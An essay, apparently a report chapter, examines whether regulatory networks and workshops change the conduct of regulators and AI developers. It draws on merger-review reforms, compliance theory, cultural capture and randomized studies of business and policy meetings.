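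Brazil shows how far this could go. It introduced a fast track for simple mergers, and one of its three competition agencies cut its average time on such cases from 39.7 to 23.7 days. In 2005 Brazil's competition tribunal ruled that the 400 million reais threshold for notifying a merger applied to sales in Brazil. The tribunal had previously counted worldwide sales, so many companies with little business in Brazil had to notify their mergers. The ruling followed the practice on local links and decided a real case, so it reached the fourth of the five levels of effect.

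Other members made similar changes for different reasons. Several countries that belonged to the European Union or hoped to join copied the EU's merger rules. For the applicants this was close to coercion, because membership depended on adopting EU law. Latvia's agency didn't consult the ICN's practices. Norway's agency modelled its reforms on the EU's rules and assumed that these conformed to the ICN's practices, which looks more like emulation than learning. The EU had cited the ICN when it changed its rules on when companies could notify mergers, so the practices may have reached some countries indirectly. Counting the laws that conform to the ICN's practices would not distinguish between Brazil, Latvia and Norway.

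Later surveys found more conformity. The ICN questioned 57 members in 2007 and received 80 replies from 100 jurisdictions in 2016, and Anderson and Culliford compared the answers:

| Recommended practice | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Review only mergers with a substantial local link | 69% | 91% |
| Use measurable thresholds, such as sales | 66% | 70% |
| Accept notice before a contract is signed | 57% | 81% |
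| Set no filing deadline where a merger must await clearance | 59% | 81% |
| Allow discussions before formal notice | 70% | 86% |

Some of the apparent progress is doubtful. The agencies graded themselves, and 38 per cent of the 2016 respondents said that the buyer's local activities alone could trigger a review. In those countries a company might have to notify regulators when it buys a firm with no local business, so Anderson and Culliford think the 91 per cent figure is too high. More members also answered in 2016 than in 2007, and the added respondents may already have had modern laws. Bach and Newman's study of securities regulators examines the wider question of whether networks change agencies or attract those already willing to change.

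No agency followed every practice in 2016. Overall conformity ranged from 34 to 95 per cent, and respondents most often blamed the difficulty of changing legislation and of winning agreement outside the agency. The smallest gain in the table was for measurable thresholds, which often require a new law. Germany and Austria have since moved away from this practice by adding a threshold based on deal value, which needs over 30 pages of guidance. Both agencies still knew the practice, but it did not solve the new problem of catching purchases of young digital companies that are worth a lot and sell little.

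### When regulators want different things

Merger procedure suited a network because a clear rule on local links saves companies money and spares agencies needless filings. Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor, argued that networks do much worse where one country's gain is another's loss. He summarised the argument in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), on the law blog Opinio Juris.

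Verdier distinguishes problems of coordination, distribution and enforcement, and AI testing could present all three. Institutes face a coordination problem when they choose a common format for reporting the number of attempts in their joint tests, because any format will do if everyone uses it. They face a distribution problem when they choose a common hacking test. All may prefer one test to several, but each would like the others to pay for retraining their staff. An enforcement problem would arise if governments agreed to ask for four weeks of testing before release, because each would be tempted to let its own developers launch after one week while foreign rivals waited.

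Verdier argues that regulators struggle to agree on rules that would benefit some countries more than others, because they answer to ministers, legislatures and industries at home. Unlike diplomats, who can trade a concession on fish for one on steel, bank supervisors can bargain only over bank supervision. The negotiators therefore tend to weaken the standard until nobody objects, or a powerful state imposes its own. Enforcement is also difficult, because a regulator under pressure at home can quietly relax an agreed rule, and a network has few ways to check for this or punish it.

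Verdier's main example is the Basel Committee, a network of bank supervisors that sets minimum levels of capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses. Its first accord raised capital levels worldwide in the early 1990s. Over time, banks persuaded their national supervisors to apply it more loosely, and the committee could do almost nothing about it. Banks then drove the second accord, which tied capital requirements to their own methods of managing risk. Similarly, securities regulators in developed markets cooperated well against fraud, but offshore centres attracted business partly through lax rules, and powerful countries had to press them through other bodies to help. Verdier counts the International Competition Network's work on merger delays among the successes, which fits his theory because the members' interests largely agreed.

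A defender of networks replied in the same symposium (Opinio Juris, *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, 2009) that states ignore treaties too, so the fair question is whether networks fail more often than the alternatives. Broad bargains can also involve so many states and subjects that they stall, as often happens at the United Nations. Specialists may see mutual benefits that diplomats at a summit would miss. Coordination is not a minor achievement either, since people sign most contracts because both sides expect to gain.

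The reply argues persuasively for the value of networks but does little to rebut Verdier's prediction about conflict. Its author concedes that networks "do not work when we would most like them to work". In the financial crisis of the time, the Basel Committee had barely responded, and heads of government had taken over through the G20. Slaughter later recalled in strategy+business that she had once been optimistic enough to see networks as "a kind of panacea". The reply also cites Raustiala's point that networks can complement treaties. A treaty could settle who bears a cost, and specialists could then work out how to measure compliance.

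## The case that incentives decide conduct and that meetings can favour industry

Specialists can agree on how to measure compliance, but that is of little use if nobody wants to comply. Some sceptics argue that meetings change little because governments and companies follow their incentives, whatever their staff hear at a workshop. Others argue that meetings change officials rather than companies, because officials come away thinking like the companies they oversee.

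### Agreements that ask for little

Governments comply with most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s several scholars, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded from this that punishment hardly matters. They argued that when a state did break a treaty, the usual causes were vague wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or changes the government could not control. They therefore thought that technical help, openness about what each state was doing, and better ways of settling disputes would work better than sanctions. Meetings can provide all three, so this "managerial" view is encouraging for their organisers.

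Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with their agreements but rejected the conclusion drawn from it, because high compliance may mean only that the agreements asked for little. In their example, a school board member finds that her district's orchestras, whose rehearsals were cut by 75 per cent, make no more mistakes over fifteen concerts than those in a district that made no cuts. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose what they sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

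The board member failed to measure difficulty. For treaties, Downs and his co-authors call it depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so they suggest estimating it from the situation at signature or the trend in the years before. By that standard, some famous treaties were shallow. SALT II, an American-Soviet agreement on nuclear arms, allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Countries made most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol before they had ratified it. Similarly, a developer that already gives outside testers two weeks with each model could promise at a summit to give them two weeks, and keep its word perfectly without changing what it does.

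As trade agreements required more of their members, the members strengthened the penalties. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. A later round of talks cut trade barriers much further, and the same governments created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set demanding limits but had no effective penalties. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 per cent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers exceeded their limit by about 3,000 tons, which vague treaty wording does not explain.

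Not all the historical evidence favours the sceptics. Downs and colleagues concede that some arms treaties that required deep cuts had no provision for enforcement, including the one that eliminated intermediate-range missiles from Europe and the one that cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. They suspect that these treaties demanded less than they seem to, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. That explanation fits the missile treaty less well, since the two sides signed it in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

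### Policies that stay on paper

An organisation can also adopt a demanding text and then work as before. Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave the classic account of this decoupling in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organisations set up departments, programmes and procedures partly because courts, funders and the public expect them. These bring legitimacy and money, whether or not they improve the work. But general rules often fit particular cases badly, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore keep their daily work separate from the rules. They leave decisions to professionals whom managers rarely check, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. A hospital, for example, may promise treatment and ignore its cure rates.

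Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie, because staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting competently and in good faith, and they overlook signs to the contrary. It is most likely where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car and reject it, but that discrediting a high-school graduate is much harder. An AI company's safety work is also hard to judge, because customers can see how a model answers but not whether the company's safety review would ever have stopped a launch.

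Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations in one industry will look alike on paper and differ in practice. Two developers might publish nearly identical safety frameworks (policies stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards) and then respond differently to the same worrying test result. Voluntary promises are especially easy to decouple from practice. Nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*).

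An investigator can use company records to tell a shallow agreement from one where the company has decoupled its policy from its work. A company that made a shallow agreement promised what was already in its incident manual before the meeting, whereas a company that decoupled its policy has a new manual but its staff handle incidents as they always did.

Meyer and Rowan themselves offer the best reply to the decoupling argument. They thought ceremony had some substance, because people who publicly support a policy also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, partly to avoid embarrassment. An engineer who wants to postpone a launch is in a stronger position if the company should wait under its own framework. The policy may then have some effect, though less than its wording suggests.

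### Two kinds of norm

How far these objections apply depends on the norm. Consider two developers, A and B, that must each decide how many attempts a model gets in a standard hacking test. They now use one attempt, but ten would be more informative. Outsiders can compare the scores only if both use the same number. In this invented table, the first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's:

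| Choosing a test setting (invented) | B allows one attempt | B allows ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **A allows one attempt** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A allows ten attempts** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither developer would switch to ten attempts on its own, because its gain would fall from 2 to 0. If they meet and agree to switch together, each gains 3 and neither has a reason to go back. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and here one conversation can change what both companies do without inspectors or fines.

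Now suppose that each developer must decide whether to wait until outside testers have finished or to release its model early. The one that releases first takes customers from the one that waits:

| Choosing a release date (invented) | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A releases early** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 5 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. This is a prisoners' dilemma. Even if the two met and agreed to wait, each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

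Repetition can change the result. Suppose the developers face the same choice at every launch, and each values a gain at the next launch at 60 per cent of the same gain today. Each threatens never to wait again if the other releases early. Waiting every time brings 3 at each launch, which is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 7.5, today. Releasing early brings 5 now and 1 at every later launch. Those later gains are worth only 1.5 today, so the total is 6.5. Waiting is therefore the better choice, as it would be for any developer that valued a gain at the next launch at more than half of the same gain today.

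The threat works only with **monitoring**. Everyone can see a launch, but a competitor may not know whether the testers had finished. If it finds out half the time, releasing early once is worth 5, plus half of the 1.5 that the developer gets if caught, plus half of the 4.5 that it gets by returning unnoticed to the agreement. The total is 8, more than the 7.5 from keeping the agreement, so the agreement fails. With these numbers, the competitor must discover at least two in three early releases for the agreement to hold.

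A penalty can make waiting worthwhile even if there is only one launch. If every early release is fined 3, the reward for releasing early falls from 5 to 2 when the other developer waits, and from 1 to −2 when it doesn't. Waiting is then better in both cases. If the authority catches only half of all offenders, the fine must be above 4 to have the same effect.

More demanding norms need stronger enforcement. Suppose the testers ask for two months instead of two weeks, so that being first is worth 7 instead of 5. Releasing early is then worth 8.5 in the repeated game, and the agreement collapses even if competitors discover every breach. Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in a model of two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation could sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about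 37 per cent.

Disclosing test settings mostly fits the first table, although a developer whose good score depends on a flattering setting would rather not disclose it. Delaying a launch fits the second. Incident reporting can fit either. Companies that share a newly found flaw in confidence may all end up safer, but a company that reports its own failure a week before a launch puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors. The safety programmes of the chemical and nuclear industries offer evidence on how much penalties matter.

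Meetings can still help with the harder norms. Even when repetition makes waiting worthwhile, both developers may keep releasing early because each expects the other to. They have to agree on a date, what counts as finished testing and how each will check the other, and a meeting is a good place to do that. The managerial scholars add that openness can discourage cheating without formal sanctions, because a breach brings less benefit when others will probably discover it.

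Constructivists would object that the payoffs in the tables are not fixed. If a company's leaders would feel bad enough about breaking their word to offset a gain of 2, they would wait when they expected the other developer to wait. That is possible, but the leaders themselves would have to feel this way, not just an engineer who had attended a workshop. Downs and colleagues admit that analysts can rarely observe such payoffs directly, and that their argument "fizzles" if real dilemmas are much rarer than game theorists assume.

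### When regulators come to think like the industry

The other objection assumes the opposite, that contact does change minds. Its best-known version concerns American banking. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under that rule, only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had based its card business, would apply. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank.

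The case is the opening example of Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, who asks why bank regulators sided with banks so often in the two decades before the crisis of 2007 to 2009. In ordinary regulatory capture, an industry turns a regulator away from the public interest through material rewards, such as the prospect of a well-paid job. Kwak argued that an industry can get the same result by influencing how officials see the world, and called this cultural capture. It works in three ways:

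- **Identity.** Officials trust people they see as members of their own group. In one experiment, trainee Swiss officers trusted members of their own platoon more than others, although chance had decided who was in which platoon.
- **Status.** Officials are readier to accept the views of people they look up to. Players who received stars after a trivia quiz got better offers in a bargaining game, although the experimenters had in effect handed out the stars at random.
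- **Relationships.** Officials find it harder to act against people they see regularly. A study of supermarket cashiers found that their speed depended on that of the colleagues who could watch them, but only if they often shared shifts.

Kwak describes a visit to a large bank by staff of the new consumer protection bureau. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he thought was from the bureau. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for the bank's regular regulator.

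Meetings can also socialise officials into industry's views. A closed workshop where a developer's engineers explain a new model to unsure officials meets Checkel's conditions for persuasion, and his theory allows for the engineers to persuade the officials. If an official hears several times, from engineers they admire, that short reporting deadlines lead to careless analysis, the official may come to regard a long deadline as common sense and forget that companies also prefer one.

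Such a belief is harder to undo than the influence of a bribe. Kwak notes that an official who favours a company for money would accept a better offer from someone else, but one who has adopted the company's outlook may not know where that outlook came from. Cultural capture matters most when an issue is complex and officials have no good way to compare rival arguments, because they then rely on people they trust. Officials who deal with frontier AI are often in that position.

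Kwak's evidence is suggestive at best. The experiments show that identity and status affect small decisions, but the banking history has no comparison group. Academic economists and several presidents also favoured deregulation, and regulators may simply have found the arguments convincing. Kwak later accepted, in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), that it is hard to identify cultural capture as the cause because regulatory decisions always have more than enough other explanations.

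Contact with industry doesn't always have this effect. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff tend to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and hear from large environmental groups as well as companies. An AI safety institute that recruits people worried about dangerous models may be more like the environmental agency.

Hooghe's survey of European Commission officials gives further reason to doubt that a few workshops could turn AI regulators into industry advocates. A sceptic can't fairly cite Hooghe to show that meetings leave companies unmoved and then assume that the same meetings transform officials. Different incentives could justify treating the two sides differently, though. A developer's staff may lose money by adopting a stricter norm, whereas an official loses little by adopting a looser one, and Hooghe found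 that socialisation mattered less when careers were at stake.

### What AI policy experts reported

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The other four were with policy experts in the European Union and Britain. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

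They counted the interviews that identified each channel of influence:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, meaning direct argument to policymakers | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Whoever writes a meeting's programme influences which questions get discussed. A workshop that spends the day on how to classify incidents and never discusses who must report them helps the companies, without their having to win an argument over reporting.

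Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, and some pointed to company efforts to narrow the EU's AI Act. The researchers define capture strictly, as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Capture in this sense is hard to diagnose because the interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

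The counts indicate which channels informed outsiders had noticed, but they do not measure how well each channel works. The researchers showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers. Few interviewees had worked in government, so few could describe such influence from the receiving end. Still, status came up in fewer than half of the interviews, so these experts evidently noticed cultural capture less than ordinary lobbying.

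### Who is missing, and who controls the model

Groups that speak for the public can get attention for one vote in Congress, but they often lack the money that companies have to send people to meetings month after month. After the financial crisis, hundreds of organisations joined a coalition that pressed Congress for reform. The work then moved to the agencies writing the detailed rules. Kwak reports that the head of one agency said more than 90 per cent of its 475 meetings over five months were probably with large institutions or corporations. A series of AI meetings could therefore favour industry more as it went on, even if the first guest list was balanced.

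*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in public debate. It cites a study of 1,000 media articles on AI in which none of the 25 most quoted people and organisations came from civil society. It also lists 27 ways in which companies can capture regulation and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The articles covered large global AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. News coverage also cannot show what happened in closed sessions.

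*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that regulators also turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. AI safety institutes also depend on these companies for access to models. Because most institutes test by agreement, a developer could respond to a harsh report by offering less time with its next model. An institute might then soften its reports without changing its views. Kwak describes an American bank regulator that seemed to attract fee-paying banks by promising lax supervision, and institutes that compete for access could face a similar temptation. The threat of reduced access is limited, however, because every major American developer now takes part in voluntary testing, and one that withdrew would have to explain itself.

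Competition law is a separate problem because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a pact among developers to delay their launches could look like such an agreement. Delaying launches is the norm that most needs mutual enforcement, but this legal risk makes it one of the riskiest for companies to settle among themselves. Agreeing on the number of attempts in a hacking test is safer, because each company can still launch when it likes.

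A regulator could avoid the problem by ordering every developer to wait, but that rule might protect the largest companies, which could afford a two-month test more easily than a start-up could. In the economist George Stigler's theory of capture, established companies welcome strict rules that keep new competitors out. The experts that Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules than about rules that protect large companies. But a rule can have both faults if large companies help to write it and it is expensive to follow but does little for safety.

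### The case for keeping developers in the room

The best reply to the capture argument is that regulators can't do their work without the companies' information. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, says in *Corrupt or Collaborative* that financial firms know more than their clients or regulators, so regulators have to deal with them closely. It adds that it is difficult to say objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting. AI evaluators also need information from companies. If an institute kept a developer's engineers out of its workshops, it might never learn which tools bring out a model's hacking ability, and wrongly conclude that the model was harmless.

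Critics of capture largely accept that contact with industry can be useful. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing. Kwak says that the repeated contact that makes cultural capture possible may also help officials get useful information. These critics are concerned about meetings where officials hear only from companies.

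To reduce the risk, Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funded from outside industry. Kwak suggests longer bans on former officials lobbying their old agencies, a public advocate in agency proceedings, or an internal "devil's advocate" who makes officials defend their positions with evidence. The organisers of a workshop on AI incidents could adapt these ideas by paying for the same consumer groups to attend every session and asking one official to argue against whatever the companies propose.

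Inviting a critic may achieve little by itself. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, warned at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the world's financial system less stable. A senior Federal Reserve official and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy. Kwak also discusses a stronger remedy, tripartism, which gives an outside group full access to the regulatory process and the legal standing to enforce the rules itself, so the group could take a company that broke the rules to court even if it had failed to persuade the regulator.

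## Do meetings cause change or attract those already willing?

Companies that tighten their incident rules after a workshop may have been persuaded or learned something there, or they may have attended because they were already willing to change. Investigators estimate the workshop's effect by comparing companies that attended with companies that did not, and the reliability of that estimate depends on how similar the two groups were beforehand.

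### An invented example

Suppose that ten companies attend a workshop on incident reporting and ten others do not. An investigator counts how many have a written reporting procedure just before the workshop and again a year later. All the numbers are invented:

| Companies with a reporting procedure (invented) | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten that attended | 4 | 7 | +3 |
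| Ten that stayed away | 2 | 4 | +2 |

The share of attending companies with a procedure could rise from 40 per cent before a workshop to 70 per cent after it, while the share among companies that heard nothing of the workshop rose from 20 to 40 per cent, perhaps because of a new law or a well-publicised accident. Subtracting the second rise from the first leaves 10 percentage points, or one company in ten, a calculation economists call difference-in-differences. The organisers could instead announce the 30-point gap between the two groups after the workshop, but 20 points of that gap existed beforehand. They could also announce the 30-point rise among attending companies, but that figure leaves out the 20-point rise among the others.

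Comparing the companies that attended with those that did not gives the right answer only if both groups would have improved at the same pace without the workshop. Suppose that three of the attending companies had already half-written their procedures, went to the workshop to check their drafts, and would have finished them anyway. The workshop would not have caused them to finish, but the count taken beforehand would not show this, because a company with a half-written procedure is counted as having none.

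The calculation can also miss a real effect. Suppose one of the absent companies adopted a procedure only because a competitor that had attended passed on its template. Without the workshop, the absent group would have gone from two adopters to three, and the attending group, improving at the same pace, from four to five. The workshop therefore led two companies to adopt the procedure directly and a third to copy it, but the calculation attributes only one of these adoptions to the workshop. This is a particular problem in studying norms, because they are supposed to spread to people who did not attend, and the faster they spread, the less the two groups will differ.

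### Letting chance decide who comes

If a programme has more applicants than places, the organisers can draw lots. With enough applicants, the winners and losers will be similar on average. *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance* (Cai and Szeidl, 2018) describes such a lottery in Nanchang, China. In 2013 a city agency invited recently founded small and medium-sized firms to join business associations, and around 5,400 expressed interest. The researchers took a random sample of 2,820, placed 1,500 of them by lot in groups of about ten, and told the other 1,320 that there was no room.

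The managers in each group, nearly all of whom owned their firms, were to meet once a month for a year. They typically toured one member's premises and then spent hours discussing subjects such as borrowing, hiring and suppliers. Average attendance was 87 per cent, helped by an official certificate for those who came to at least ten of the twelve meetings. Firms in the comparison group could earn the same certificate by answering the researchers' surveys, so the certificate could not explain a difference between them and the firms whose managers met.

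The meetings raised sales by 8.1 per cent during the year they took place, relative to the firms left out, and by 10.3 per cent a year after they ended. Firms that met also scored higher on management practices, such as how often they assessed their employees, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much firms' scores vary).

Managers might have learned to talk about good management without practising it, so Cai and Szeidl asked one randomly chosen worker in each of 739 firms how the firm assessed and rewarded its staff. The workers' answers showed an improvement of about the same size. This method checks directly for decoupling, and an investigator could use it at an AI developer by asking engineers, rather than the policy team, what happens when a safety test goes badly.

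The lottery mattered because the firms that wanted to come were unusually large. The researchers surveyed 124 firms that had not responded to the invitation. On average, these had half as many employees and a third as much revenue as the firms in the study. Anyone who had compared the associations' members with other young firms in Nanchang would have mistaken much of that gap for a benefit of the meetings.

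Even with a lottery, the gap between the two groups would overstate the total gain if invited firms took customers from the firms left out. Cai and Szeidl thought this was a minor problem, because taking customers would not explain why management improved. The results also apply only to firms that wanted to join, so they don't show how meetings would affect unwilling firms. In AI, unwilling developers may be the ones whose cooperation matters most.

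Organisers who cannot turn people away can still randomly choose whom to invite. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) did this in *How Research Affects Policy*, at a 2016 convention for newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors. They invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session on collecting local taxes and left 937 uninvited. A presenter described trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay, and listed features that made the letters work, such as stating the deadline and mentioning possible fines.

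Only 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors came. Younger mayors were 7 percentage points more likely to attend than others, and mayors with a college education were 15 points more likely, so comparing attendees with non-attendees would have repeated the mistake in the organisers' first announcement in the invented example. The researchers instead compared all the invited mayors with all the uninvited ones and attributed the difference to the mayors who attended.

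Interviewers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited. In the uninvited group, 31.7 per cent of respondents said that their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised this figure by an estimated 10.3 percentage points. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The session probably had an effect, but its size is very uncertain. The estimate was almost identical when Hjort and colleagues used only the answers of tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to give a flattering account.

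Because the mayors were invited at random, the change can be attributed to the session, but it is unclear how the session caused it. The trials may have convinced the mayors, or the mayors may simply have learned that such letters existed. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without the evidence would have worked equally well, so the mayors may have been following the advice of people with prestigious affiliations rather than weighing evidence.

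Weather occasionally determines whether a meeting takes place, as a lottery would. In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to begin, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The completed programme lists who would have presented which paper. Everyone on it had already chosen to come, so a difference in willingness could not explain what happened to their work.

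De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, estimated the effect of the cancellation using data on 29,142 papers. They compared papers from the cancelled meeting with those from the association's previous three meetings, and subtracted the change over the same period at a similar Midwest conference that went ahead every year. Papers from the cancelled meeting were about five percentage points less likely to be cited within four years. By this estimate, holding the conference raises a paper's chance of being cited by about 40 per cent.

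The comparison would be misleading if the papers accepted in 2012 were weaker than usual at one conference but not at the other. The available evidence suggests this did not happen. The authors' publication records and affiliations had followed similar trends at the two conferences, and the result held when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between individual authors. If anything, the estimate may be too low, since the authors had already prepared their talks and the association posted the printed programme to all participants.

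### What participants pass on

The Brazilian session took place once, whereas the Nanchang groups met every month. To find out what repetition added, Cai and Szeidl also put 466 of the managers in a one-time group with people from other monthly groups. By the end of the year, the average manager had received business referrals from 2.2 more people in the monthly group than in the one-time group, and was doing business with 1.2 more of them. The single meetings led to an average of only 0.08 people who made referrals and 0.3 business partners per manager. In a hypothetical game, managers were also willing to entrust more money to a member of their monthly group than to someone from their one-time group.

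These results suggest that people can learn a technique in a single session but need repeated contact before they will rely on one another. A developer's incident responder, for example, would probably have to meet the other attendees several times before telling them about a near miss the company had kept quiet.

Trust also has to compete with commercial interest. Cai and Szeidl told randomly chosen managers about two opportunities that few firms knew of. One was a government grant of up to 200,000 renminbi, then about $32,000, which a competitor could use to win customers. The other was a savings product paying almost 7 per cent a year to the manager personally, which would do little for a competitor's business. The researchers then counted how many of the managers they had *not* told applied for each. The table shows how much more likely these managers were to apply if at least one member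 of their group had been told:

| Rise in applications when a group member knew | Grant for the firm | Savings product for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with fewer competitors | 41 points | 34 points |
| Groups with more competitors | 20 points | 36 points |

Competition roughly halved the spread of news about the grant and made no clear difference to the spread of news about the savings product. The managers seem to have talked freely except where talking could help a competitor. Even then they still shared some news, since the rise was a substantial 20 points.

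The companies at developers' meetings compete for many of the same customers. The Nanchang result suggests that they would readily share a warning about criminals who attack every company's models, because hearing it gives a competitor little advantage over them. They would be slower to share a cheap way of testing models that let them launch earlier than others. An observer who measured only how much information the companies exchanged could miss this difference.

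A study in Africa removed most of this rivalry, but few practices spread. Fafchamps and Quinn (2018), in *Networks and Manufacturing Firms in Africa*, had factory managers in Ethiopia, Tanzania and Zambia judge a competition for young entrepreneurs. J-PAL's *Generating Social Connections for Better Business Practices Among Firms* gives the sample as 337 managers. Each manager drew a card from a bag that assigned them to judge alone or on a particular committee. Most committees had five or six members, who met three times, heard twelve applicants and had to agree on a ranking. The managers who judged alone came only once and read the business plans under exam conditions.

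Fafchamps and Quinn chose managers from different sectors so that few would be business rivals, and focused on practices useful to almost any firm, such as advertising or having a bank account. The managers remembered their fellow judges, and some talked to them again after the competition. But only two practices, registering for value added tax and having a bank current account, spread significantly between firms.

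Timing may partly explain the tax result. All three countries were making large changes to their VAT laws, so managers had an immediate reason to ask one another what to do. The legal changes cannot alone explain the result, because they applied equally to managers on every committee, but they may explain why news about tax spread when advice on advertising did not. A workshop on incident reporting might similarly achieve more in a year when new reporting duties take effect.

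Some companies will not change their minds even when they all hear the same evidence. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues showed Brazilian officials research findings on programmes for young children. On average, the officials moved their estimates towards the findings and gave more weight to larger studies, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

When the conference was cancelled, less established authors seem to have lost the chance to improve their papers, while better-known authors lost citations from people who would have sat in the same session. Using the same data, de Leon, McQuillin and a colleague also found that the cancellation made participants 16 per cent less likely to write a later paper with someone else from the conference. New partnerships tended to form within existing circles instead. If AI evaluators behave similarly, a network's meetings may matter most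 to a small institute that would otherwise work only with those it already knows.

### Governments that join the same organisations

Governments are not randomly assigned to international organisations, so researchers have to separate influence from selection statistically. They use records of which governments belonged to which organisations and how each government behaved afterwards.

Bearce and Bondanella (2007), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, asked whether governments that belong to more of the same organisations come to want more similar things. They inferred what governments wanted from their votes in the United Nations General Assembly, and found that shared membership was associated with growing similarity over the long run. The link appeared for organisations with a developed formal structure but not for looser ones. This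 is some evidence that selection isn't the whole explanation, because if friendly governments simply joined the same organisations, the looser ones should show the link too. But governments that expect to grow closer may also be more willing to set up a demanding organisation. General Assembly votes may also be a poor measure of what governments want, because little depends on them and governments sometimes trade them for aid or favours.

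Greenhill (2010), in *The Company You Keep*, looked at conduct instead of votes. He compared how governments treated political opponents and people in custody with the records of the other members of the organisations they belonged to. Governments whose fellow members had better records tended to improve. Using the other members' records is helpful because a government that joins an organisation for trade does not choose each fellow member by how it treats prisoners. But the government still chooses the organisation. If it has already decided to become more liberal, it may seek out liberal partners, and they may demand reforms before admitting it. The improvement would then result from the decision or the demand, even if the officials never learned anything from one another.

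Bach and Newman's *Transgovernmental Networks and Domestic Policy Convergence* (2010) offers the closest comparison to the AI safety institutes because it concerns agencies that cooperate directly. It examines whether regulators' ties with their foreign counterparts helped to explain which countries adopted rules against insider trading (buying or selling shares on the strength of confidential information) and which enforced them. Separating the two is useful because a country can pass a law for show and never prosecute anyone. But a regulator that already intends to prosecute has good reason to seek foreign help, for instance to trace trades made through a bank abroad, so its foreign ties may reflect that intention rather than create it.

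Such studies usually measure membership before conduct and control for each country's wealth, political system and earlier record. These steps help account for recorded differences between countries. They cannot account for a minister's private decision to reform, which may come before both the membership and the change in conduct. The half-written procedure in the drawer, from the invented example, corresponds to that decision.

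### Practices that pay and practices that cost

The studies differ in how far up the five levels of effect their outcomes reach. The levels describe safety practices, so they fit some of these cases only loosely:

| Study | What decided who took part | What the researchers measured | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Szeidl | Lottery among applicants | Management practices, confirmed by workers | Fourth |
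| Hjort and colleagues | Lottery for invitations | Use of tax reminders | Fourth |
| Fafchamps and Quinn | Lottery among managers who turned up | VAT registration and bank accounts | Fourth |
| de Leon and McQuillin | A hurricane | Citations of papers | None above the first |
| Bearce and Bondanella | Governments' own choice | Votes at the United Nations | Second at most |
| Greenhill | Governments' own choice | Treatment of prisoners and opponents | Fourth, perhaps fifth |
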